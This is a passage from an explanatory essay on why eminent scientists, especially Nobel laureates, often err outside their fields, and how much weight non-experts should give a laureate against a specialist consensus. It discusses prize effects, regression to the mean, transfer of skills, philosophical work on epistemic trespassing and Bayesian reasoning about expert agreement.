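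Borjas and Doran defined each mathematician's "comfort zone" as the two fields in which he or she had published most before the medal year, plus the 15 fields most closely related to each, out of 73 in all. Before the medal, medallists and contenders both published about 5% of their papers outside this zone. Afterwards the figure rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists.

The medallists also published about 24% fewer papers a year than the contenders' record would predict, partly because unfamiliar work is slow. A paper outside the comfort zone took about 0.2 years longer to produce. The medal led to roughly 0.6 more such papers a year, so the extra time came to about 12% of each year (0.6 × 0.2), which accounts for half the decline. Borjas and Doran suggest that medallists are also freer to take more leisure, or to follow their curiosity into subjects where success is less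 likely. The medallists' papers were cited less often, and more of them were never cited at all.

Some Fields medallists have done well in other fields. Stephen Smale won the medal in 1966 for work on shapes in many dimensions and later made important contributions to chaos theory and economics, although he had started on chaos several years before the medal. David Mumford moved from algebraic geometry to computer vision. René Thom's case is more mixed. His "catastrophe theory", about how gradual causes produce sudden changes, became fashionable in the 1970s, and enthusiasts applied it to subjects as different as embryos and prison riots. The mathematics was sound, but in 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* that many of the applications had almost no basis.

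### Regression to the mean

A drop after a prize can occur even if the prize has no effect. Any outstanding result is partly skill and partly luck, and luck doesn't last. People chosen for an extreme result will therefore tend to do less well next time, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. In the simplest model,

expected next score = average + *r* × (last score − average),

where *r* is the share of the variation between people that comes from lasting differences in ability. Say that scientists score 50 on average and that *r* is 0.6. Someone who has just scored 90 should expect 50 + 0.6 × 40, or 74, next time. This person is as able as before and still far above average, but a journalist comparing the two scores might well blame fame.

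Borjas and Doran dealt with the role of luck by choosing contenders who had also reached a very high level, so it should have faded equally in both groups. Luck is harder to account for in other studies. Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues (2023), in *Resting on Their Laureates?*, compared 140 winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine with 176 winners of the Lasker Award, a major American prize for medical research, matched by field and age. Laureates published about one more paper a year than their matches in the ten years before the Nobel, and about one fewer ten years after it.

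Bhattacharya and colleagues also measured how new the ideas in each paper were by finding the most recently coined medical term in its title or abstract. Before the prize, the laureates' ideas were one to three years newer than those of the Lasker winners. After the prize, they were usually older.

Bhattacharya and colleagues think the most compelling explanation is that speeches and committees take laureates away from the laboratory. They also think laureates may have less left to prove, or that an exceptional run may have been bound to end. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison aligns both groups by the career stage at which the Nobel winner won, so the laureates have just had a very good decade, while the Lasker winners may have had theirs at any time.

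Age is another problem. *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* (2023) reports that laureates' work after the prize received a median of 80.5 fewer citations than their work before it. The drop was 2 for winners of MacArthur Fellowships, large American grants to promising people, but they were 42 on average, while the laureates were 66.

Regression to the mean also applies when a scientist changes field, with *r* in the formula now standing for the correlation between ability in the old field and ability in the new one. Suppose a physicist's talent for physics is 4 standard deviations above the average scientist's, which is roughly 1 in 30,000. If the correlation between talent for physics and talent for medical research were 0.3, we should expect this person to be 1.2 standard deviations above average in medicine, or about the best in a group of nine. Someone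 at that level would be a promising student, but the specialists are also talented and already trained. Nobody has measured this correlation among top scientists, and it is surely higher between neighbouring fields.

### What transfers

Psychologists have studied for over a century how much learning one thing helps with another. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. The participants got much better at this but improved far less at judging other shapes and sizes. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. The benefit to unrelated skills was smaller in better-designed studies and close to zero in the best ones.

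A scientist's judgement about which results look suspicious probably depends on familiar patterns, most of which apply to only one subject. Chess players rely on similar patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master could replace most of the pieces from a real game, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage. The master's memory wasn't especially good in general, but the master had learned thousands of patterns from years of play.

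General methods do sometimes transfer. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested graduate students on everyday problems about statistics and evidence. Psychology and medical students improved considerably over two years, while chemistry students didn't improve at all. Chemists can usually purify their ingredients and repeat a reaction, so they get less practice thinking about how two groups of patients may differ. This fits Pauling's mistake about Cameron's patients fairly well, although students' test scores are weak evidence for why he made it.

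People who know the right idea may not see that it applies to a new problem. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students found this unaided. Others first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, and about 30% of them solved the problem. Once the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about 75% solved it.

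Luis Alvarez saw a connection between fields when he thought of using meteorite dust to measure how long the clay layer at Gubbio took to form. His main contribution to the asteroid claim was in physics, and he relied on others for the geology.

### Why clever people make these mistakes

Intelligence protects people from some errors much better than from others. Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students a series of reasoning problems for *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, did better on problems that had a clear logical answer. But they were about as likely as the others to let money already spent sway a decision, or an irrelevant number sway an estimate. They were also no better at avoiding *myside bias*, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports one's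 own side. In one problem, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to let Germany ban an equally dangerous American one, and those with higher scores showed this bias as much as the rest.

Intelligence may not help much against myside bias, but there is little reason to think it makes the bias worse. Some psychologists have claimed that it does, because clever people are better at finding excuses. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that Americans who were good with numbers were more politically divided in how they read a table of data on gun control. This result has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no such link in a large representative sample in 2023.

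Feeling like an expert is different from being clever. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of which were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more often they claimed to know the invented terms, even after allowing for how much they really knew. The pattern persisted when people were warned that some terms were fake. In another experiment, people who had just done an easy geography quiz, and so felt knowledgeable, were more likely to say they had heard of places that don't exist.

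In the experiments, people who felt expert in biology overclaimed, or professed knowledge they didn't have, about biology in particular. Their confidence didn't simply carry over to other subjects, so the results don't quite show that a laureate would overclaim outside their field. A physicist would first have to come to feel like an expert on vitamins, for example. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts overclaim less, while people who merely think they are experts overclaim more. Laureates outside their own field could easily belong to the latter group, especially if audiences keep treating them as authorities.

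A related claim is that feeling expert makes people closed-minded. Victor Ottati and colleagues reported this in 2015 and called it the "earned dogmatism effect", reasoning that society allows experts to be dogmatic. When Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments with more people in 2018, the effect appeared with only some ways of making people feel expert. The effect is too unreliable to explain why Pauling wouldn't accept the Mayo trials.

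Lilienfeld and colleagues, who compiled the list of laureates with odd beliefs, suggest that success may make some laureates feel they know everything. They also suggest that the openness to strange ideas that helps a scientist make a great discovery may later lead the same person astray. Both ideas are reasonable, but nobody has tested either on laureates. Many cases may have a simpler explanation, which is that laureates have ordinary human biases and know too little about the new field to catch their own mistakes, and that fewer people are willing to point those mistakes out.

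### When outsiders win

There is also good evidence that outsiders sometimes succeed where specialists have failed. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied InnoCentive, a company that posts other firms' unsolved research problems online and offers prizes for solutions. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166 problems that the firms' own laboratories hadn't solved. People who submitted solutions were more likely to win if they described the problem as further from their own field.

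This may not contradict the pivot penalty, because the people who send in solutions are a self-selected group. According to an earlier paper by Lakhani and colleagues on the same problems, about 240 people looked at each one and only about 10 submitted anything. In total, there were around 40,000 looks, 1,700 submissions and 49 solved problems. A biologist who opens a problem about polymers will close it without submitting anything unless they happen to know a trick from biology that solves it. Distance from the field may therefore be associated with winning among those who submit, even if most outsiders would have no chance.

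The problems were unusual too. Specialists had already tried them, so few that standard methods could solve were left. Someone with different methods has an advantage on the remaining problems that they wouldn't have on a typical problem in the field.

Outsiders can also produce most of the successes just because there are more of them. Suppose 1,000 insiders and 10,000 outsiders each write one paper on a question, and 7.4% of the insiders' papers and 2.2% of the outsiders' are hits, the rates Hill and colleagues found. The insiders would write 74 hits and the outsiders 220. Outsiders would write about three quarters of the hits, although each outsider would be less than a third as likely as an insider to write one.

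The citation data don't support the theory that outsiders take bigger risks, and so fail more often but also produce more of the greatest successes. Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers closest to their authors' earlier work with the most distant tenth. The close papers were three to seven times as likely to be among the most cited, and their advantage was larger for the top 0.1% than for the top 10%.

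In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that outsiders can also gain an opening in a field when a leading scientist dies. They studied 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. After each death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the same areas, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, or to have expected little welcome if they did.

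So a field's leaders can keep good ideas out, which is a reason not to treat specialists' opinion as final. But the areas in this study were very small, often a single line of research within one part of biology, and most newcomers were already life scientists. They were more like a cardiologist who takes up a neighbouring question than a physicist who announces a cure for cancer.

InnoCentive's customers also tested the solutions and paid only for those that met their requirements, so the winning solutions had passed a test that most outsiders' ideas would fail. The public often hears a laureate's claim about another field before anyone has tested it this way, because the laureate's name is enough to get it attention.

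## Is it wrong for an expert to give opinions in another field?

Scientists do worse on average when they move far from their earlier work, but that doesn't mean they should keep quiet about other fields. A chemist has as much right as anyone to an opinion on cancer. Philosophers disagree about how confident such an opinion should be, and about whether a famous scientist has special duties when giving it in public.

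Ballantyne started the debate by naming the problem *epistemic trespassing*, which means passing judgement in a field where one lacks an expert's evidence or skills ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). He uses Linus Pauling as an obvious case but is mainly interested in ordinary researchers working on questions that several fields share.

### Ballantyne's argument

The argument has five steps.

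1. To answer a field's questions reliably, people need enough of its evidence and enough skill in interpreting that evidence.
2. Some questions need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Ballantyne calls these *hybridized* questions.
3. An expert in only one of those fields therefore lacks something needed to answer the question reliably.
4. An expert who realises this has a reason to be less confident, unless there is good reason to think that the gap does no harm in this case. Ballantyne calls such a reason a *defence*.
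5. Defences are seldom available.

He concludes that these experts should usually either learn the other field or stop holding a confident view on the shared question.

Ballantyne's main example is free will. Philosophers used to study it with definitions and thought experiments, but neuroscientists now report unconscious brain activity that comes before apparently free choices. A philosopher who is sure we are free but has never looked at this research is trespassing, and so is a neuroscientist who is sure we aren't but has never asked what "free" means. In *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor complains that scientists who claim to have solved an old philosophical problem often haven't understood it. Ballantyne offers as a model the philosopher Al Mele, who learned enough of the science to judge it for himself.

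Ballantyne thinks some gaps in an expert's evidence don't matter. A mechanic who knows a five-minute test and a much longer test for the same engine fault can skip the long one if the quick one is reliable enough. Lacking another field's evidence is a problem only if your own isn't enough, but he thinks that knowing a question is hybridized, meaning that it spans more than one field, gives you reason to doubt that your own evidence is enough.

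He leaves open how much confidence an expert should lose, and in some cases it may be none. Suppose a geologist is 80% sure of a claim, then learns that chemists have relevant data she hasn't seen. She thinks the data would raise her confidence to 95% if favourable and cut it to 20% if not. To be consistent, she must think there is an 80% chance that the data are favourable, because 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. The missing data alone give her no reason to lower her confidence rather than raise it. But if she were 99% sure, she would have to be almost certain that the chemists had no evidence against her claim, which is much harder to justify.

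The argument is stronger when the outsider lacks the field's skills, because then even the original 80% may rest on a misreading. It is also stronger for fringe claims, because nearly everyone who has seen the evidence the outsider is missing rejects them, which is a good sign that the evidence counts against them.

### The three defences

An expert might defend giving opinions in another field by arguing that the field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne uses this defence against astrologers, who know a great deal about astrology that he doesn't. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a field is worthless, and its members may be able to show that the critic has misunderstood it. Kary Mullis, for example, dismissed the research on HIV and AIDS and was wrong about what it contained. A milder defence is that the other field's evidence could only support the expert's own view. Such one-sided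 evidence is also rare, since the evidence on a disputed question usually points in several directions.

Another possible defence is that the expert's own field settles the matter. A physicist can reject a perpetual-motion machine without studying its gears, because the conservation of energy rules out every design. Few arguments are that strong, and Ballantyne adds that anyone who claims to have one should be able to explain why the other experts are still arguing.

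The remaining defence is that one's skills carry over to the other field, and he expects it to be among the most common. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for example, doesn't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Skills alone wouldn't be enough, because the outsider would still need the other field's evidence. The outsider also has no track record there, and the experiments on transfer suggest that success in their own field is a poor substitute. If a classical pianist who hasn't studied jazz claims to play it like Oscar Peterson, we should ask to hear them play it before we believe them.

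Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. They still don't excuse the trespassing, because knowing whom to defer to and how cautiously to dissent takes long experience in the field, which outsiders almost always lack. An oncologist in 1976 would probably have known how often comparisons with old hospital records had misled doctors. Pauling could easily have understood the problem, but he would have needed someone to warn him about it.

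An outsider can still work on the question. Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion on it, and thinks investigating is often fine even when a confident opinion isn't. Pauling was investigating when he asked the National Cancer Institute for a randomised trial, but he and Ewan Cameron were giving a confident opinion when they announced "strong evidence" that vitamin C tripled most patients' survival.

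An outsider can also answer a narrower question, or make a conditional claim, such as "if the chemists have measured this correctly, then something hit the Earth." Or the outsider can ask a colleague from the other field to check the answer. Ballantyne compares this to an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land, but he acknowledges that an outsider can't easily tell whether the colleague's views are typical. Pauling worked with a surgeon, for example, but the surgeon already believed in the treatment.

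### Abusing authority

Ballantyne's principle applies only to experts who realise they are out of their depth, and he predicts that many won't. He cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject often fail to notice how little they know. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (2018), he and David Dunning, one of the psychologists the effect is named after, want to find out how common trespassing is and whether it comes from good judgement or a lack of it.

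Joshua DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that a good explanation of why trespassing is wrong should also cover trespassers who don't admit to it, such as Pauling, and should depend on the trespasser being an expert in something. A plumber who is sure that vitamin C cures cancer has gaps in evidence at least as large as Pauling's, but people don't usually worry about the plumber's opinion.

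DiPaolo thinks experts who give opinions in another field do wrong when they abuse their authority, using the trust they earned in their own field to persuade people who can't check claims in the other. An engineer who lectures relatives about politics does little harm, because the engineering degree doesn't impress them.

Some scientists see it much the same way. *Advocacy* reports on interviews with 47 climate scientists about colleagues who campaign, and lists "abuse of authority" among the concerns. Audiences trust scientists to stay within their expertise because they can't see where it ends. One interviewee said that scientists who speak outside their expertise without saying so also damage their credibility on the subjects they do know. But the interviewees found it difficult to say where one area of expertise ends and the next begins.

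DiPaolo's explanation fits Pauling well, but it doesn't cover private mistakes. A laureate who believes in telepathy and tells nobody isn't abusing any authority, but still holds a belief without good grounds. So Ballantyne and DiPaolo have probably identified separate faults that often occur together.

A speaker can also misuse authority without claiming expertise. *Pseudoexpertise* distinguishes trespassers from people who pose as experts, and its example of a trespasser is the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who makes remarks about philosophy without claiming to be an expert on it. A laureate seldom needs to claim expertise, because the interviewer will mention the prize.

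### Neighbouring fields

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson thinks that much of what Ballantyne calls trespassing is proper. Fields overlap, and some are part of others, so training in one often makes a person competent in part of another. For example, an estate agent who has seen hundreds of sales may spot a mistake in a mortgage document, and the lender should take it seriously.

Watson's main example is a haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) who is in charge of a patient's care. An oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the haematologist rejects the advice because the patient can't absorb enough food to survive one. Overruling the oncologist is clearly responsible, because the haematologist understands enough oncology to follow the advice and knows more about this patient. This is true even though the haematologist hasn't shown that oncology is irrelevant, has no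 conclusive proof from haematology, and isn't relying on skills carried over from another subject.

The example is less damaging to Ballantyne's view than it looks. He defines fields by their questions, and the question here is whether this patient should have a transplant. The haematologist has the evidence needed to answer it, while the oncologist lacks some of it. Haematologists also manage many bone marrow transplants, so the haematologist is barely outside their own field.

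Watson is still right that suspicion is a poor starting point when two fields are close. The approach also usefully limits a person's authority to the overlap between the fields. A hospital's lawyer can explain the legal definition of brain death but shouldn't comment on ventilator settings. On this view, Pauling could speak with some authority about how vitamin C reacts in the body, but not about whether Cameron's patients and controls were comparable.

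### Who draws the borders?

*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, makes a more basic objection. Experts in a field certify one another, so a group can keep its authority over a subject without knowing much about it. Smith calls this "epistemic squatting". His examples include a school of macroeconomists who, in his view, built models that bore little resemblance to the real economy, cited each other's papers and won Nobel Prizes. He also asks why philosophers should have special authority over religion when Dawkins has written about it for years and sociologists study it too.

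Smith also complains that Ballantyne considers the harms of trespassing but ignores its benefits. Outsiders bring new ideas, force specialists to raise their standards, and find it easier to break with a mistaken consensus. When researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear, each group had more novel ideas for the other groups than for its own. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks while health agencies were advising most people against them, and the agencies changed their advice within months. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) similarly argues that science would have missed some important discoveries without trespassers.

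Most of these benefits come from investigating and suggesting, which Ballantyne allows. A roofer can propose a new kind of knee pad without being sure that skaters will wear it. Scientists can work on an idea without believing it, just as investors can back new companies without expecting all of them to succeed. Smith could reply that few people will spend ten years on an idea they think is probably wrong. That is true, and a field may benefit from some overconfident people, but their confidence is still unjustified.

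The worry about squatters is harder to answer. An outsider who thinks a whole field is worthless can argue in defence that it has nothing relevant to offer, but so can any crank. Smith himself notes that the people who exposed the weak fields in his examples mostly came from neighbouring fields, which supports Watson's view that these are the outsiders most worth hearing.

### Three test cases

Ballantyne uses the extinction of the dinosaurs as an example of a hybridized question, and his verdict on it is the best one because his argument applies to both sides. Luis Alvarez's 1980 team consisted of a physicist, a geologist and two nuclear chemists. They had good grounds for thinking that something had hit the Earth, but weaker grounds for saying what it killed and how. Most dinosaur specialists, for their part, couldn't judge the iridium measurements, so they had little reason to be sure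 that an impact wasn't responsible. Alvarez proved right, but that doesn't show he was entitled to be certain in 1980, eleven years before geologists identified the crater.

The other accounts help less here. Smith can count the case as a success for outsiders, but we can't learn from that how sure anyone should have been. Nuclear physics and palaeontology hardly overlap, so Watson's approach gives Alvarez little authority on the fossils. DiPaolo would have no obvious objection to a paper in *Science*, whose readers could check the measurements. Alvarez's remark to the *New York Times* that palaeontologists were like stamp collectors is more open to objection, since it encouraged the public to discount the specialists on a physicist's word.

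Now take a statistician who criticises a weak field. Suppose the researchers testing a new therapy measure 20 outcomes in each study and report whichever one is significant at the usual 5% level. If the therapy does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The statistician can say that these studies are weak evidence without knowing anything about the therapy. Saying that the therapy doesn't work would go too far, because there may be better evidence elsewhere. The 64% figure could also be wrong. If all 20 outcomes measured nearly the same thing, the chance of a false positive would be little more than 5%, and it might take a specialist to notice the overlap.

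Watson's approach handles this case best because it gives the statistician authority only over the methods. Ballantyne can reach the same result by arguing that statistical skills carry over to other fields. But he would first ask the statistician to justify commenting on another field, which seems to put the burden on the wrong person when the mistake is in the part of the work the statistician knows best. Smith's worry about squatters also applies, because researchers in a field with bad methods may reject good criticism.

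*How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a critique of breast-screening policy, applies the word "trespassing" to a Canadian guideline panel. Kidney specialists chaired the panel in 2011 and 2018, and it had no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. Deciding whether screening saves lives partly means interpreting large trials, which a kidney specialist with the right training may do as well as a radiologist. Radiologists also have a professional interest in screening. But judging whether a trial's X-ray images were good enough takes someone who reads such images. Whether screening saves lives is therefore a hybridized question, and a panel with both kinds of expertise could have answered it better.

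The last case is a laureate who repeats what the specialists think. Satta (2022) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* that this isn't trespassing, because accepting other people's testimony doesn't count as judging the matter for oneself. A physicist who relies on vaccine researchers when saying that vaccines don't cause autism is as entitled to that belief as anyone else.

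DiPaolo's account adds the most here, because the remaining risk is in how the laureate speaks. In 2016 more than 100 laureates, few of them experts on crops, signed a letter urging Greenpeace to stop campaigning against genetically modified food. They accurately reported that scientific and regulatory agencies had repeatedly found such food safe. They also suggested that opposition to golden rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A, might amount to a crime against humanity. Golden rice was still in development, and researchers disagreed about how much activists had delayed it, so the signatories had no consensus to repeat and were using their prizes to support their own judgement.

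### What a laureate owes the audience

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that when experts speak outside their field and the audience might take it for expert testimony, they should say that it isn't. Satta thinks this may be enough in a television interview but not in court, and describes a case where the stakes were high.

In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face during an escape attempt. The state tried him for attempted murder, which required an act that could have killed the guard. Nobody has ever caught HIV from being spat on, but a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon testified as experts that it was possible. Both had read about AIDS on their own. The defence's witness, who directed research on HIV, said the virus in saliva is inactive. The jury convicted Weeks, and the appeal courts upheld the verdict. The two outsiders may not have decided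 the case, since an infectious-disease doctor had also told the jury the risk was low but not zero.

Satta argues that jurors will more easily remember that a witness was an expert than which remarks came with a disclaimer. The rules of evidence also allow only qualified experts to give expert opinions, so a judge who lets the witness continue implies that the witness is qualified. He concludes that expert witnesses should say nothing that requires expertise they lack.

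Newspaper readers forget disclaimers. The headline will mention the Nobel Prize, and an editor may cut the sentence that begins "I'm not an expert on this". A laureate who disagrees with the specialists can help readers more by explaining what the specialists think and why. Pauling could have told reporters that many cancer doctors distrusted his comparison because he and Cameron hadn't assigned patients at random. Readers would then have known about a serious objection and could have asked their doctors about it. Laureates can also say which part of the argument rests on their own expertise, and send the reporter to a specialist for the rest.

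Experts speaking outside their field should take more care when people could be harmed by acting on their advice. A wrong theory about dinosaurs harms nobody, but a laureate should usually wait for a proper trial before publicly promoting a claim that might lead patients to refuse a treatment that works.

### The speaker's confidence and the listener's

These rules concern how sure speakers should be and what they should say, so whether a speaker follows them doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Satta still thinks trespassing gives jurors some evidence against a claim, because an outsider is less reliable and perhaps less trustworthy, and because the side that called the outsider may have failed to find a qualified expert who would say the same thing. The last reason also applies outside court. If the promoters of a medical theory keep quoting a physicist instead of a doctor, they may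 have failed to find a doctor who agrees with them.

But a listener's confidence needn't match the speaker's. A laureate may have data the listener hasn't seen, and the listener may know of specialists' objections that the laureate has ignored. Listeners can't easily solve this problem by assessing the rival experts themselves. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that non-experts who try this make much the same mistake as an expert who trespasses on another field, because judging which expert is more trustworthy also takes expertise they don't have.

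## How much weight should a non-expert give a laureate against the field?

People who can't follow the science may still have good reasons to trust one expert more than another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, looks for such reasons in the case of a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, and can't become an expert before having to decide. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

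1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including the credentials they hold
4. any interests or biases that might distort their views
5. their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these five sources of evidence, but novices often can't find them. The other four are usually easier to find when a laureate contradicts a field.

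### Judging the arguments

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only an expert can check it and *exoteric* if a novice can check it too. Most of a scientific argument is esoteric. A novice can't tell whether Frank Asaro and Helen Michel measured iridium correctly, or how strongly their result points to an asteroid. But a novice can see that Cameron and Pauling shouldn't have compared survival times counted from different starting points.

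Novices who can't follow an argument may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He puts less trust in quick, smooth answers, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

Counting each side's replies can easily mislead a reader when a laureate takes on a whole field. The laureate may have written a book that answers every known critic, while most specialists have never written about the theory because refuting an idea that none of their colleagues believe does little for a career. Many of the laureate's arguments therefore go unanswered. Pauling had a reply to each of the Mayo Clinic trials, but a reader who only counted replies would have missed how weak his later ones were.

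### Counting the experts

On a fringe claim, a simple count of experts goes heavily against the laureate. Goldman warns that such counts can mislead. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, asking them all reveals nothing more than asking the guru.

He shows this with Bayes's rule. Suppose a novice learns that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio is

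[P(X believes | true) ÷ P(X believes | false)] × [P(Y believes | true, X believes) ÷ P(Y believes | false, X believes)],

where the upright bar means "given that". If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's opinion changes nothing. The same holds if Y copies X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right.

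Suppose a specialist rejects 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones. A rejection then divides the odds that a claim is true by 3. If a second specialist just repeats the first one's opinion, the odds don't change further, but if the second is equally accurate and fully independent, the two rejections together divide the odds by 9. A colleague who reads the first specialist's reasons and sometimes finds a mistake falls between these cases. If she agrees with 90% of the correct rejections and 60% of the mistaken ones, the two rejections together divide the odds by 3 × 0.9/0.6, or 4.5.

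Experts can add evidence without running their own experiments, as long as they read each other critically. Goldman thinks novices can often presume that scientists do read each other critically, unless the novices accept the radical view that scientists reach their beliefs entirely by negotiating with each other, regardless of what nature is like.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could count experts unless they have evidence against doing so. His general principle is that if we know nothing about whether a factor matters, we may assume for now that it doesn't. Goldman replied that novices do know something, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. This is a good answer, since most specialists have read the same textbooks and the same few famous papers.

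Another philosopher, David Coady, has defended rumours, which Goldman uses as an example of worthless agreement. People tend to pass on a rumour only if they find it believable, so a widespread rumour is one that many people have judged believable. This is compatible with Goldman's formula, because a teller who filters out some false stories is not just copying. But the filter is weak if the tellers can't check the story.

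The size of a field matters less than how many separate ways its members have checked the claim. Most doctors who accept that HIV causes AIDS have never studied the question, so their number is weaker evidence than the fact that the haemophilia studies and the effects of antiviral drugs both support the claim.

Even a heavily discounted consensus can outweigh a laureate. Suppose the opinions of 1,000 specialists count as only three independent rejections, each of which lowers the odds of the claim by a factor of 3. Together they lower the odds by a factor of 27. If a laureate's support raises the odds by a factor of 5, they still fall by a factor of 27/5, or 5.4, overall. The laureate's supporters need the same discount, since a hundred people who sign one open letter have usually read the same few pages.

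### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement among experts. Examiners pass trainees who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. By this standard, an oncologist's ordinary qualifications were more relevant to a cancer trial than Pauling's prize in chemistry. But credentials can't show that a whole field is sound, since homeopaths certify one another too.

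Interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be because companies paid for analyses of drugs they already expected to do well. But since so few company-funded analyses were unfavourable, a reader could learn little from another that wasn't.

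Herbalife paid Louis Ignarro, which is a strong reason to discount what he said about its product. Even without such payments, anyone who has defended a theory for twenty years has a reputation to protect, and specialists have both reputations and grants to protect. Goldman worries most about a bias that affects a whole discipline, because a novice who consults more of its members will encounter the same bias.

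An alleged bias should also be one that could have shaped the field's view of the claim in dispute. Drug companies' money, for example, might explain why doctors like a patented drug, but it can't explain why physicists doubt telepathy.

### One laureate out of 650

A laureate's support is some evidence for a claim, but how much depends on how the reader came to hear of it. Suppose a claim's odds of being true are 1 to 200, given that specialists reject it but before counting any laureate's support. Suppose also that any one laureate would endorse a claim of this kind with probability 0.01 if it were true and 0.002 if it were false. These numbers are invented and fairly generous to laureates. Using the success rate of claims that laureates have already adopted as the starting odds would count the endorsement twice.

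If a reader picks one laureate in advance, asks about the claim, and hears that the laureate endorses it, the likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.002, or 5. The odds that the claim is true improve to 1 to 40.

Newspaper readers are in a different position. They hear about whichever laureate happened to endorse the claim, so all they learn is that at least one did. If there are 650 laureates, a round number close to the true total, and each endorses the claim with probability *p*, the chance of at least one endorsement is

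1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁵⁰.

The probability that at least one laureate endorses the claim is 99.9% if the claim is true and 72.8% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, because some laureate would probably have endorsed the claim even if it were false. Knowing the laureate's name doesn't help if the newspaper would have reported any other laureate's endorsement just as readily.

The result changes again if the reader learns that exactly one laureate endorsed the claim and the other 649 did not.

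| What the reader learns | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laureate picked in advance endorses it | 1% | 0.2% | 5 | 2.4% |
| At least one of 650 endorses it | 99.9% | 72.8% | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| Exactly one of 650 endorses it | 0.96% | 35.5% | 0.03 | 0.01% |

A single endorsement now counts strongly against the claim. On these numbers, a true claim should attract 6.5 laureates on average and a false one 1.3, so having only one supporter is much more typical of a false claim. The full count would favour the claim only if there were at least four supporters.

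The calculation assumes that, given whether the claim is true, each laureate decides independently of the others. Each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992, which hardly matters by itself, but 649 of them multiply to about 0.005.

In practice, silence is usually much less informative. Many laureates died before the claim appeared, and most of the rest have never heard of it. They would be silent whether or not the claim was true, so their silence has a ratio of 1. If only 20 laureates had examined the claim and would have said so if they supported it, one endorsement and 19 silences would give a ratio of 4.3. With 100 such laureates, one endorsement and 99 silences would give a ratio of about 2.3.

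The silences may also have a common cause. If the claim appeared only in an obscure chemistry journal, nearly all the physicists are silent because they never saw it, so their silences shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence. The laureates who shook their heads at Luc Montagnier's talk in 2010 had heard his case, so their failure to support him is much stronger evidence than the silence of laureates who weren't there.

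### How a famous name affects reviewers

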